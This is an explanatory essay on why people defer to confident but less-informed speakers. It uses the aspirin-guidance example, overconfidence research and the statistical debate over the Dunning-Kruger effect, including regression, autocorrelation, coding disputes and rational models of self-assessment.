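# Deference to confident but less-informed speakers, and how expertise affects credibility

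## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Deference to confident but less-informed speakers is the habit of accepting a claim because the speaker sounds sure, even when a better-informed person is available. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study it, as do philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people get knowledge from one another. People often complain that those who know least speak with the most certainty, that audiences believe them, and that online media have made this worse.

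Suppose a healthy woman of 66 is wondering whether to start taking low-dose aspirin every day. Her neighbour tells her confidently that everyone over sixty should take it because it prevents heart attacks. Her pharmacist says that she probably should not start, that the answer would be different if she had already had a heart attack or stroke, and that her risk of bleeding matters too.

The pharmacist is closer to the evidence, which gives an accurate adviser good reason to hedge. In *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades preventive treatments, advised people aged 60 and over without cardiovascular disease against starting daily aspirin. In the pooled trials, low-dose aspirin lowered the odds of a non-fatal heart attack by about 12% and raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58%, with no clear effect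 on deaths from cardiovascular disease. For people aged 40 to 59 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%, the panel left the decision to the individual. It claimed only "moderate certainty" for either conclusion.

The neighbour is not a fool, though, since doctors gave healthy older adults the same advice for years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Nearly half of adults mistakenly think benefits of daily aspirin outweigh risks* describes a November 2024 survey of 1,771 US adults, in which 48% still thought that the benefits outweigh the risks for most adults. Fortune reported that another 39% were unsure and 13% answered correctly. Among respondents with no personal or family history of heart attack or stroke, 29% of those under 40 answered correctly, compared with only 7% of those aged 60 and over, possibly because older people remember the earlier guidance. Here, a less-informed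 speaker is just someone who knows less about the matter at hand than another available speaker. He may be cleverer than his listener, and he may be repeating what an expert once told him.

### Five claims in one

The popular complaint bundles together five claims, and each of them needs its own kind of evidence:

- Less-informed people overrate themselves. To check this, researchers have to compare what people believe about their performance with the performance itself.
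- Less-informed people express more confidence than informed people do. This is a comparison between speakers, and it concerns what they show, whatever they privately feel.
- Listeners reward confidence, by believing the surer speaker or following the surer speaker's advice.
- Media give such speakers more reach than they would otherwise have.
- The whole pattern has become more common, which only records over time can establish.

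Any of these could be true while the others are false. If confident speakers usually know more, listeners who reward confidence do well on average and lose out only in the exceptions. A salesman who knows how little he knows can still sound certain, so media could spread false certainty even if nobody overrated their own knowledge. The pattern could also be both real and very old. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), recounts that Socrates asks in Plato's *Charmides* whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one.

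In *Psychological and Behavioral Consequences of Confidence in Knowledge*, Parker, Somerville and colleagues (2025) remark that the popular press and researchers on judgement seem to hold very different beliefs about what confidence leads to. Those beliefs probably affect how people interpret other people's confidence.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overrating oneself" can mean three things, which Moore and Healy (2008) separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* after finding that researchers had often treated them as one. Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. Overprecision is being surer that one's beliefs are correct than their accuracy warrants.

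Suppose a class takes a ten-question quiz and every student gets three questions right. Anna thinks she got five and the others averaged six. She overestimates her score by two points but doesn't overplace herself, because she thinks she did worse than her classmates when she did equally well. If any score from two to eight would not surprise her, she isn't overprecise either. Ben knows he got three but thinks the others got only one, so he overplaces himself without overestimating his score. Over many quizzes, Carla's guesses are a point too high about as often as they are a point too low, and she assumes everyone else did as well as she did, so on average she neither overestimates nor overplaces. But she is overprecise, because she is certain of her exact score each time and is often wrong.

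These combinations appear in real data. Moore and Healy had 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard. They paid participants for accurately estimating their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the easy quizzes, people underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points on average but overplaced themselves by 0.48. On the hard ones, they overestimated their scores by 0.79 and underplaced themselves by 1.36. The two errors were negatively correlated across the 18 quizzes (r = −0.64).

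Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity. After a quiz, people have a rough idea of how they did and a much rougher idea of how others did. They sensibly mix that idea with what they expected beforehand, and the rougher the idea, the more they lean on the expectation:

estimate = w × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − w) × (impression after the quiz)

Suppose everyone expected a score of 5 but scored 1. A student who gives her expectation an illustrative weight of one quarter when judging herself, and one half when judging others, will guess 2 for herself and 3 for them. She has overestimated her score and still thinks she is behind. If everyone scores 9 instead, the same weights produce a guess of 8 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score and thinks she is ahead. This also helps explain why the best-known findings of overestimation come from hard trivia questions,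 and the most impressive findings of overplacement come from ordinary activities such as driving.

The model assumes that people's impressions of their own performance are noisy but right on average. That is reasonable for a trivia quiz, but less clearly so for the neighbour, who may never find out how his medical advice turned out.

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants placed 90.5% confidence in ranges that contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. Moore and Healy's theory does not explain why. Of the three kinds of overconfidence, this one seems closest to what people mean when they complain that someone is too sure of himself. But participants whose estimates of their own score were further off also tended to give wider ranges (the correlation was 0.54), so people who were surer did tend to be closer to the truth, even though they were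 too sure.

The popular complaint is about a type of person, so it seems to assume that someone who shows one kind of overconfidence tends to show the others. The evidence for this is unsettled. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, compared people's overconfidence across tasks, occasions and measures, and found mixed evidence for a stable trait. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found a reliable "core overconfidence" that lasts over both short and long periods, and argue that the three kinds are distinct but share this core. They also grant that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, so the two papers' conclusions are closer than they look. Some people may well be overconfident in general, but a single inflated guess is weak evidence that a person is one of them.

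### From overrating oneself to sounding sure

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated speaker makes claims with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are true. Calibration is different from knowing a lot, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated without any special knowledge of coins.

Less-informed people can overrate themselves and still be less confident than experts. Overrating is the gap between how sure someone is and how often they are right, whereas the comparison with an expert concerns only how sure each of them is. Suppose a layman is right on 40% of his medical claims and thinks he is right on 65%, while a doctor is right on 90% of hers and thinks she is right on 85%. He overrates himself by 25 points and she underrates herself by 5, but she is still 20 points more confident than he is. For him to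 be more confident, his confidence minus his accuracy would have to exceed the same figure for her by more than 50 points, the difference in their accuracy. This can happen, but the wider the gap in knowledge, the more overrating it takes.

Moore and Healy's averages have this shape. On the hard quizzes participants got 0.71 questions right and thought they had got 1.50, more than double. On the easy ones they got 8.86 and thought they had got 8.64. They overrated themselves most where they believed they had done worst. That is a comparison between quizzes and not between people, so it shows only that heavy overrating and low confidence can go together. Even the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that low performers on a task overestimate themselves more than high performers do, is about the size of the excess and leaves open who ends up surer. (David Dunning's own short version, in the Association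 for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, is that people without expertise lack what they would need to notice its absence.)

Speakers can also sound more or less sure than they feel, and listeners have access only to expressed confidence, the certainty a speaker shows in words, voice or manner. The neighbour might privately think his advice is only 60% likely to be right and still say it flatly, because that is how he talks. The pharmacist might be almost certain that the answer depends on the patient's history and bleeding risk, but a conditional answer sounds like doubt even when the speaker has none. So less-informed people could sound surer than experts without *being* surer, and an experiment that records only private estimates of quiz scores would not detect this.

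### Credibility and deference

How the listener weighs what each speaker says depends on the speaker's credibility, meaning how competent and honest she thinks the speaker is. These are separate judgements. She may trust her neighbour's honesty completely but not trust the neighbour's medical knowledge at all. She may also suspect that the pharmacist, though competent, wants to sell her something else.

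The large survey reported in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) shows the same split. According to Social Science Space's *Survey Says Most People Trust Scientists* (2025), 78% of respondents saw scientists as qualified but only 57% saw them as honest. So at least 21% saw scientists as qualified without calling them honest. A speaker who seemed sincere would offer those people something that a list of qualifications does not.

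Deference is adopting or acting on a claim because of who says it, without judging the evidence oneself. The woman would be deferring if she took the pharmacist's word for it, but if the pharmacist took her through the trials and she weighed them and agreed, that would be persuasion.

Taking someone's word is often sensible. The task force's review of aspirin's benefits covered 13 trials with 161,680 participants, and few patients could assess those for themselves. The philosopher Alex Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that a reliable person's word is evidence, so someone who relies on it has evidence for their belief.

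Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski, go further and hold that people should set their own judgement aside entirely on matters where they have no expertise and can identify others who do. They argue that a layperson's reading of the evidence is much less reliable than an expert's, so mixing it in mostly adds error. An ideal reasoner could give her own reading the tiny weight it deserves, but real people tend to overrate their own judgement and may do better to leave it out. Jennifer Lackey objects that if an expert says something obviously absurd, the listener's own judgement surely ought to count. Worsnip thinks this objection works better against deferring to a lone expert than against deferring to a broad consensus, which seems right, since many established scientific results sound absurd at first.

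Someone who defers, then, has not yet made a mistake. The popular complaint has force only if she defers to the wrong person.

### Whom to defer to

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts while remaining a novice. He defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A merely reputed expert is someone people widely believe to have both. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and other experts' ratings, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

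The arguments are hard for a novice to use directly, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true. She can still follow the debate, and if one speaker answers every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, because they can come from a skilled debater or a well-coached witness as well as from someone with long familiarity with the subject.

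Relying on how many people agree can also mislead. In the aspirin survey, nearly four people shared the neighbour's view for every one who had it right, so if the woman asked around, she would probably become more convinced that he was correct. Goldman compares such cases to rumours, which become no more credible when a second or third person merely repeats them. Agreement adds support when the people who agree have some competence and have done some checking of their own.

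Track records look more promising, but only if someone can assess them. Worsnip, following Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen, notes that you can't check whether a speaker has usually been right without an independent way of knowing the answers, and if you have that, you hardly need the speaker. Experience won't settle the aspirin question either. If the woman takes a tablet every day for five years and has no heart attack, she cannot know whether the tablets helped prevent one.

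That leaves her with credentials and interests, which work well enough here because the pharmacist has relevant training and the neighbour has none. Elizabeth Anderson argues that laypeople can easily use roughly these criteria to identify trustworthy experts on climate change. Worsnip replies that the criteria mostly track status, so they will not persuade anyone who thinks the institutions that confer it are biased. As a compromise, he tentatively suggests treating people with the public status of experts as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable.

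All of this takes effort, but a listener can observe a speaker's manner at once. The listener may therefore fall back on the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker is more likely to be right. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they did in the sophists' time and still do in adversarial courts.

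## Whether the least skilled overrate themselves the most

People usually cite *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) as evidence for the first part of the complaint. The paper makes two claims. The first is that the people who do worst on a given task overrate themselves by the largest margin. The second explains this pattern by proposing that the skills people need to do a task well are often the same skills they need to tell whether they have done it well. The pattern could be real even if the explanation were wrong, and much of the dispute since 1999 has been about whether the pattern needs a psychological explanation at all.

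Kruger and Dunning used "incompetent" to mean less competent than one's peers at a particular task, not stupid. They made no claim about how the same people would do at other tasks.

### Jokes, logic and grammar

All the participants were Cornell undergraduates. In the first study, 65 of them rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Eight comedians replied to the researchers' emails, but the researchers dropped one whose ratings didn't agree with the others'. In the second study, 45 students answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a guide to the law school admission test. In the third, 84 students answered 20 grammar questions, and in the fourth, 140 students worked through ten puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

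The students then rated their own ability as a percentile among their peers, from 0 (the bottom) through 50 (average) to 99 (the top). In the last three studies, they also estimated the percentile of their test score and the number of questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning therefore measured both overplacement and overestimation, though their most famous figures concern overplacement.

The students in the bottom quarter by score were at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The other three quarters placed themselves too high by only about 6 points on average, though the top quarter placed themselves too low.

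The graph of these results has become better known than the paper. Economics from the Top Down's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022) describes its layout. The four groups are on the horizontal axis, one line shows each group's average test result, and another shows its average self-rating. When both lines are in percentiles, the first looks almost the same in every study, because sorting people into quarters puts the group averages near 12, 37, 62 and 87 whatever the test, so all the information is in the second line. In the 1999 graph, that line started well above the first and ended below it.

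These are the percentiles at which students in the bottom and top quarters scored, and at which they thought they had scored:

| Test | Bottom quarter, actual | Bottom quarter, own estimate | Top quarter, actual | Top quarter, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

In every row, the bottom quarter placed themselves below the top quarter. They also rated their general ability lower (68th percentile against 74th for logic, 67th against 72nd for grammar, and 55th against 76th for the card puzzles). Kruger and Dunning did not find that the least skilled are the *most* confident, although their finding is popularly described that way.

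The logic study is an apparent exception. The bottom quarter thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly and the top quarter thought 14.0, but the true figures were 9.6 and 16.9. With only 11 students in one group and 13 in the other, the difference of 0.2 is meaningless, but the guesses were so close that a listener would have learned almost nothing from them about who had done well. On the card puzzles, by contrast, the bottom quarter thought they had solved 5.5 out of ten and had solved 0.3, while the top quarter had solved all ten and guessed just under nine. The low scorers were further from the truth here than in any other study, yet the more confident students were still the better ones.

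Kruger and Dunning didn't expect the pattern on every task. People need some knowledge or experience to think they can produce right answers, and most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. When people misjudge themselves on such tasks, they tend to rate themselves as worse than their peers, as Moore and Healy's participants did on the hardest quizzes.

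### How noise and optimism can produce the same graph

Regression toward the mean occurs when two measures are imperfectly correlated, so that people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. The children of very tall parents, for example, are tall, but on average not quite as tall as their parents. Self-ratings and test scores correlate weakly, so people with very low or very high scores will on average rate themselves closer to the middle. A graph of self-ratings by test-score quartile will then show overrating at the bottom and underrating at the top.

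Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that regression to the mean "virtually guarantees" some overrating among low scorers. But they argued that regression alone should make the top and bottom groups equally wrong about themselves, whereas the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times as large as the top quarter's.

That answer rules out regression alone as the explanation, but not regression combined with the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. Kruger and Dunning's students showed this effect. In the joke study, they placed themselves at the 66th percentile on average, though the average percentile has to be about 50.

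The arithmetic is short. Measure scores and self-ratings in standard deviations from the average score (a standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, and about two thirds of people fall within one of the average). Let the two correlate at 0.3, and let everyone add the same 0.39 standard deviations of optimism. A group's average self-rating is then

self-rating = 0.3 × score + 0.39

If scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter has an average score of −1.27. Its average self-rating is 0.3 × (−1.27) + 0.39, or about +0.01, so its members overrate themselves by 1.28. The top quarter has an average score of +1.27 and an average self-rating of about +0.77, so its members underrate themselves by 0.50. People in the second-lowest quarter overrate themselves by about 0.6, and those in the second-highest by about 0.2.

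In this calculation, everyone has the same optimism and the same weak link between actual and estimated performance, and no group has a special deficit. Without the optimism, the bottom group would overrate itself by 0.89 and the top group would underrate itself by 0.89, which is the symmetry that Kruger and Dunning looked for and did not find. The optimism adds 0.39 to the bottom group's error and takes 0.39 off the top group's. For the bottom group's error to be four times the top group's, as in the 1999 study, the optimism would have to be about 0.53.

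The example also comes close to some of the real data. Self-ratings of +0.01 and +0.77 correspond to roughly the 50th and 78th percentiles, and the students with the card puzzles put themselves at the 53rd and 79th. (The correlation in that study was a little higher, about 0.4.)

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this argument in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). They repeated the basic study, found the same lopsided errors, and showed that the imbalance disappeared once they removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. In the worked example, likewise, everyone would rate themselves too high by the same 0.39 if self-ratings tracked scores perfectly, and the errors at the two ends would mirror each other if nobody were optimistic. Krueger and Mueller also looked for measures of insight that could explain the errors but found none.

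Few people outside the field noticed the criticism. A 2021 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, observed that critics had been making the point in top journals for nearly twenty years and that the message still wasn't getting through.

But the low scorers' mistakes can still be real even if the pattern has a statistical explanation. The correlation of 0.3 in the example has two very different possible explanations: luck in the scores, or people not knowing how well they did.

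Luck can make low scorers look overconfident even when they judge their ability correctly. Suppose two equally skilled students each expect to get 12 questions out of 20 right, which is what their skill would earn them on average. One guesses well and scores 14, and the other guesses badly and scores 10. A researcher who sorts them by score will record an overconfident low performer and an underconfident high performer. In the British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala call this "double dipping" because the researcher uses the same score to rank people by ability and to measure how wrong they are about themselves. Bad luck therefore lowers a student's rank and also makes the student look more overconfident.

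The remedy for luck in the scores is to rank people on one set of questions and measure their errors on another, since bad luck on the first set won't carry over to the second. When McIntosh and colleagues did this in *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and error was −0.43 when people judged their own performance and −0.57 when they compared themselves with others. This is good evidence that luck doesn't fully explain the pattern, at least on their tasks. The method doesn't remove noise in the self-estimates, which also weakens their correlation with scores and flattens the line relating the two.

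If the pattern comes mainly from people's uncertainty about how they did, low scorers really do overrate themselves, though perhaps not for discreditable reasons. They may be relying on their prior expectations, as in Moore and Healy's model. The vaguer people's impressions of their performance, the less their estimates vary with their scores, so those who do badly estimate too high. High scorers would underrate themselves for the same reason.

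The neighbour with his views on aspirin is too sure of himself whichever of these is true. But the answer bears on whether people like him have a blindness that better-informed people lack.

### What random data can and cannot prove

A more drastic version of the statistical objection has circulated widely online. Blair Fix, who writes Economics from the Top Down, argues that the famous graph shows autocorrelation, meaning that it compares a variable with itself. The graph plots each group's overrating, which is its self-rating minus its score, against its score. Because the score appears on both sides, a relationship tends to appear even in random data, and Fix concludes that the effect is an artefact.

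Random data can make the least skilled appear to overrate themselves the most. If a computer gives people random scores and random self-ratings, the self-ratings average the 50th percentile in every quarter of scorers. The bottom quarter's scores average near the 12.5th percentile, so it appears to overrate itself by 37.5 points, while the top quarter appears to underrate itself by the same amount.

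But random self-ratings are a strange baseline, because they imply that nobody has any self-insight. A student who got every question right would be no more likely to think she did well than a student who got every question wrong. If people were really like that, low scorers would badly overrate themselves, and that would be a remarkable finding. The simulation proves only that the graph cannot show that low scorers have less insight than everybody else, because a population in which everyone equally lacks insight produces the same graph.

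Plotting the difference between self-rating and score against the score uses each score twice, but that alone doesn't produce the effect. If everybody knew their own score exactly, the difference would always be zero and the graph would show no gap. The gap appears only when self-ratings rise less steeply than scores do. How much less steeply has to be measured, and it varied a lot in the 1999 studies. Guesses of the number of right answers correlated with actual scores at 0.54 in grammar and 0.50 on the card puzzles, but no self-rating in the logic study correlated with scores above 0.19.

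Simulations are more informative when run under different assumptions. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes online tools and studies on reasoning, simulated 1,000 people at a time, each with a measured skill and a self-assessed skill, and changed the assumptions between runs. One run simulated a test on which some people get the lowest or highest possible score. People at the very bottom of such a test cannot underestimate their score, and people at the very top cannot overestimate it. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) bases its explanation on limits of this kind.

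The card puzzles show how much the ends of a scoring scale can matter. The bottom quarter averaged 0.3 right answers out of ten, so on average they could have underestimated their scores by at most 0.3 but overestimated them by up to 9.7. The top quarter had perfect scores, and as Replication Index points out, a student who gets everything right can err only by doubting a correct answer. Still, the ends of the scale limit only the direction of people's errors. Students who had solved almost nothing could have guessed one or two, but they guessed 5.5.

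### Looking for a special deficit

If the quartile graph can't distinguish a special deficit from a general one, researchers need a different test. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed two in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), using data from 929 people who had taken an intelligence test and rated their own intelligence.

Gignac and Zajenkowski first tested whether self-ratings scatter more widely among less intelligent people, as they should if those people have less idea of where they stand. They fitted a straight line predicting self-rated intelligence from measured intelligence, then took each person's distance from the line, ignoring whether the person was above or below it. If less intelligent people's self-ratings scatter more widely, these distances should shrink as measured intelligence rises. The correlation between distance and measured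 intelligence was −0.05, which is close to zero.

The second test checks whether the line relating self-ratings to ability flattens at the low end. It would flatten if self-ratings followed ability fairly well among able people, but people below some level didn't notice how much less able they were. Gignac and Zajenkowski found no such flattening.

Both tests check whether low scorers depart from the pattern that holds for everyone else, not whether they overrate themselves. In the worked example above, the line is straight and the scatter can be equal throughout, so both tests would show no Dunning-Kruger effect even though the bottom quarter overrates itself by 1.28 standard deviations. The first test can also miss a real deficit, because low scorers who all overrated themselves by exactly the same amount would have no scatter.

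Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how the two researchers had converted people's self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants marked one of 25 columns, which Gignac and Zajenkowski spaced five IQ points apart, from 40 to 160. Someone who marked column 20 got a self-rated IQ of 135, which is the 99th percentile. Hiller thinks such a person more likely meant that they were brighter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112.

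The choice of coding can change the errors a great deal. If someone at the 15th percentile, with an IQ of 84.5, marks column 10, the original coding gives a self-rating of 85, which is almost exactly right. Hiller's gives 96, which is 11.5 points too high. At the other end, someone with an IQ of 115.5 who marks column 23 is 34.5 points too high under the original coding but only 3.5 too high under Hiller's. Hiller also noticed that the brightest participants in this study overrated themselves on average, whereas in most studies they underrate themselves. That would make sense if the original coding had inflated their answers.

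Gignac and Sophie von Stumm, another researcher on self-rated intelligence, replied to Hiller in correspondence that his version also assumes something about what participants had in mind. Hiller accepted that he had not tested this assumption or shown beyond doubt that the original coding was wrong.

The labels on the scale don't establish which coding matches how participants read it. A critical forum post, *The Dunning-Kruger of disproving Dunning-Kruger*, quotes the labels, which divided the 25 columns into five blocks of five: very low, low, average, high and very high. In the original coding, "average" runs from an IQ of 90 to 110, which covers about half the population and is a sensible use of the word, but "very high" starts at 140, which about one person in 250 reaches. In Hiller's coding, "very high" starts at about 114, which is much more natural, but "average" covers only the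 42nd to 58th percentiles. Participants may well have followed neither coding.

The effect of recoding on the results is also hard to predict. Hiller's examples measure how far people are from their true IQ, while the unequal-error test measures how far they are from the fitted line. His coding makes a step near the middle of the scale worth 1.5 IQ points and the last step at either end worth 7.5. If low scorers mostly marked columns near the middle and high scorers marked columns further up, recoding would make the high scorers scatter more, which counts against a Dunning-Kruger effect. But it would also make the line flatter at the low end and steeper at the high end, which counts in favour of one. Hiller recommended rerunning both tests on the recoded data, or on other studies in which people had rated themselves in percentiles or guessed their scores.

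Clearer Thinking has data of roughly that kind. Its researchers asked people how many out of 100 random people of their own age and gender they would beat on an intelligence test, which gives a percentile directly. They found that self-assessed IQ rose only slightly with measured IQ. They also applied both of Gignac and Zajenkowski's approaches and found a Dunning-Kruger effect, though they have doubts about how to interpret all of the results. This gives Hiller's objection some support, because the effect appeared when the question avoided the problem he identified.

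Other studies have had mixed results. Curtis Dunkel, Joseph Nedelec and Dimitri van der Linden (2023) repeated Gignac and Zajenkowski's analysis on another sample and found a statistically significant but small effect. They measured self-rated intelligence by combining the answers to two questions, one with six options and one with four, and rescaling the total to resemble an IQ score. Hiller thinks this has much the same problem, and Dunkel told him that leaving the answers untransformed would probably have been the most valid method. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

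Gignac has changed his position slightly. He has questioned whether the unequal-error test is valid for this purpose, and *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) instead combines curved regression lines with a method that fits the line locally, so that a bend at one end can show up without affecting the rest. The paper's subtitle describes the effect as a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population", meaning people with very low IQs. This is closer to Dunkel's small effect than the titles of the two papers suggest.

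The results that differ most from the sceptics' come from Britain. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) used data from a nationally representative study that has followed people from birth. They combined participants' scores on 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and compared them with what the participants had said at 10 and 16 about their school performance and how clever they were. Combining so many tests should remove much of the luck from the scores. They applied Gignac and Zajenkowski's models as well as Dunkel's, and found the Dunning-Kruger effect.

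Adamecz and colleagues define the Dunning-Kruger effect as a weaker link between ability and self-assessment at lower levels of ability, which is not quite the same as overconfidence. A less able girl who underestimates herself would count as evidence for it, just as an overconfident boy would. Males relatively overestimated their abilities and females relatively underestimated them, but the effect did not depend on gender. The study therefore supports the idea that less able people know less about where they stand, but gives much weaker support to the idea that they overrate themselves.

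### People who weren't trying

All these analyses assume that people with low scores tried and failed. Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, suspect that many of the most dramatic cases come from people who didn't try. They had 11,229 results from a low-stakes science literacy test, along with each person's estimate, made right after the test, of how well they had done. They then simulated the same number of people answering every question at random.

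People who answer a test at random can make the least skilled seem to overrate themselves. On a test with four options per question, they will get about 25%. If they also pick their self-rating at random, it will average about 50%, so they will appear to overrate themselves by 25 points on average, and many by far more. This gap doesn't measure self-knowledge, because they never considered how well they had done.

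Nuhfer and Fleisher concluded that at least 90% of participants had taken the test sincerely. As a group, these people judged themselves imperfectly but reasonably well, and were as likely to rate themselves somewhat too low as somewhat too high. Nearly all the people who grossly overrated themselves could have been guessing at random. Earlier work by Nuhfer's team had similar results. Eric Gaze, a member of that team, wrote in Social Science Space that nearly 80% of unskilled students had estimated their ability fairly well and 3.9% had significantly underestimated it, leaving roughly one in six who had significantly overestimated it.

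These figures usefully supplement the quartile graph, because a graph of averages can't show whether everyone in the bottom group is moderately overconfident or a few are wildly so. But they show only that random guessing could account for the overconfidence, not that it does. A person who answers sincerely but knows nothing about science will also score near chance, and if they have no idea how badly they did, their self-rating may be more or less arbitrary too. Such a person is hard to tell apart from a random guesser in the data, and the dispute is about the difference between them. Guessing also seems a poor explanation of the 1999 card puzzle results, because it would be odd for inattentive students to solve almost none of ten problems and then claim to have solved more than five.

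Nuhfer and Fleisher's finding that people were as likely to rate themselves too low as too high is compatible with the better-than-average effect. Their finding concerns overestimation, which is judging one's own performance too highly, whereas the effect is a kind of overplacement, which is ranking oneself too highly against others. Kruger and Dunning's logic students showed both patterns. As a group, they guessed that they had 13.3 answers right, close to the true average of 12.9, but still placed their scores at the 61st percentile.

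Defenders of the effect have also looked beyond tests on students. A reply to McIntosh and Della Sala in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, cites a 2021 study by Lyons and colleagues. In that study, the people who were worst at telling false news from real news showed little awareness of it, and were the most willing to trust and share false stories. The trust is expected, because trusting false stories is nearly the same as failing to spot them. The sharing is stronger evidence because it is a behaviour, which regression in people's self-ratings can't produce. But people can share a story for reasons other than confidence in their own judgement.

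### Whether the ablest are the most overconfident

Most critics have argued that the Dunning-Kruger effect is smaller than it looks or doesn't exist. Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, think it runs the other way. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they reanalysed data from thousands of participants in large replication datasets, using a statistical model that allows for randomness in both people's scores and their predictions of those scores. They found that the more able people were the most overconfident. Dawson still considers overconfidence a universal human trait, so on this account the less able are overconfident too, but to a lesser degree.

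The correction for scores deals with the problem of the two equally good students, one lucky and one unlucky. In the worked example, self-ratings rise by 0.3 for each unit of score. Dividing that figure by the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill and not luck, gives the rise for each unit of real skill. If the reliability is 0.6, self-ratings rise by 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 for each unit of skill, so less able people still overrate themselves more. For the pattern to reverse, self-ratings would have to rise by more than one unit for each unit of skill. That requires a reliability below 0.3, which means more than 70% of the variation in scores would be due to luck.

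The reversal can be more plausible in real data. In Kruger and Dunning's grammar study, the top quarter scored 7.2 points higher than the bottom quarter and guessed 4.0 points higher, so guesses rose by about 0.56 per point scored. The pattern would reverse if the test's reliability were below 0.56, which might be possible with only 20 questions. In the logic study, however, guesses didn't rise with scores at all, so no correction for luck in the scores could reverse the pattern. Dawson and de Meza's result must therefore depend on datasets in which people's predictions follow their scores fairly closely, or on the other part of their model, which handles randomness in the predictions.

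A test score can reflect two kinds of luck. A student may guess blindly and happen to be right, and since she can't see that luck, it would be unfair to call her underconfident for not claiming the point. She may also be lucky that the test covers the chapters she has read. In that case she knows the answers, and she is correct if she says she did well. Removing this second kind of luck changes the question from how well people judge what they have just done to how well they judge their general ability. Both questions are worth asking, and their answers may differ.

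Dawson and de Meza's finding conflicts with *Skill and self-knowledge*, which also took luck out of the ranking, by using separate trials, and still found that the less skilled overestimated themselves more. The conflict with the British cohort is weaker, because Adamecz and colleagues measured how closely self-assessments follow ability, not how far they exceed it. The studies also differ in their tasks and in how they treat noise in self-assessments. Dawson and de Meza had a theoretical reason to expect their result, since they believe that overconfidence signals real ability. They may still be right, but a reversal this large needs checking on data where the same people took two versions of the same test and both guessed their scores and ranked themselves, so that luck, optimism and lack of insight can be told apart.

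## Whether low skill makes one's own errors harder to see

Kruger and Dunning argue that people need the same skills to do a task well and to tell whether they have done it well. Psychologists call this the dual-burden account. For example, a student needs the same grammar rule to avoid writing "between you and I" and to see that it is a mistake. If she doesn't know the rule, the phrase looks fine to her.

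To test this, Kruger and Dunning gave some of the students in their card-puzzle study a short lesson in the logic of the puzzles. The low scorers who took the lesson then judged their earlier answers more accurately. So knowledge can help people see their own errors, but we can't tell from this result how much the low scorers had originally overrated themselves because they lacked that knowledge.

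The rival explanation is that, as in Moore and Healy's model, people who have only a vague impression of how they did fall back on what they expected, and most people expect to do fairly well. This explanation does not require low skill to make one's own errors harder to see.

### A model of marking one's own test

*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) expresses the two explanations as versions of one model and compares how well each predicts people's guesses about their scores.

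The model describes a test-taker who reasons perfectly from imperfect information. She starts with a prior belief about her ability, θ, which may be optimistic or pessimistic. Each question has a difficulty, β, and her chance of answering it correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so she has an even chance when her ability matches the difficulty. (For multiple-choice questions, Jansen and colleagues adjusted this to allow for lucky guesses.) After each question, she forms an impression of whether she was right. The probability that this impression is wrong is ε (epsilon), so her chance of believing that she was right is

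(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

The first term covers right answers that feel right to her, and the second covers wrong answers that she doesn't notice are wrong. She always knows whether her answer is right if ε is 0, but her judgment is no better than a coin toss if ε is 0.5.

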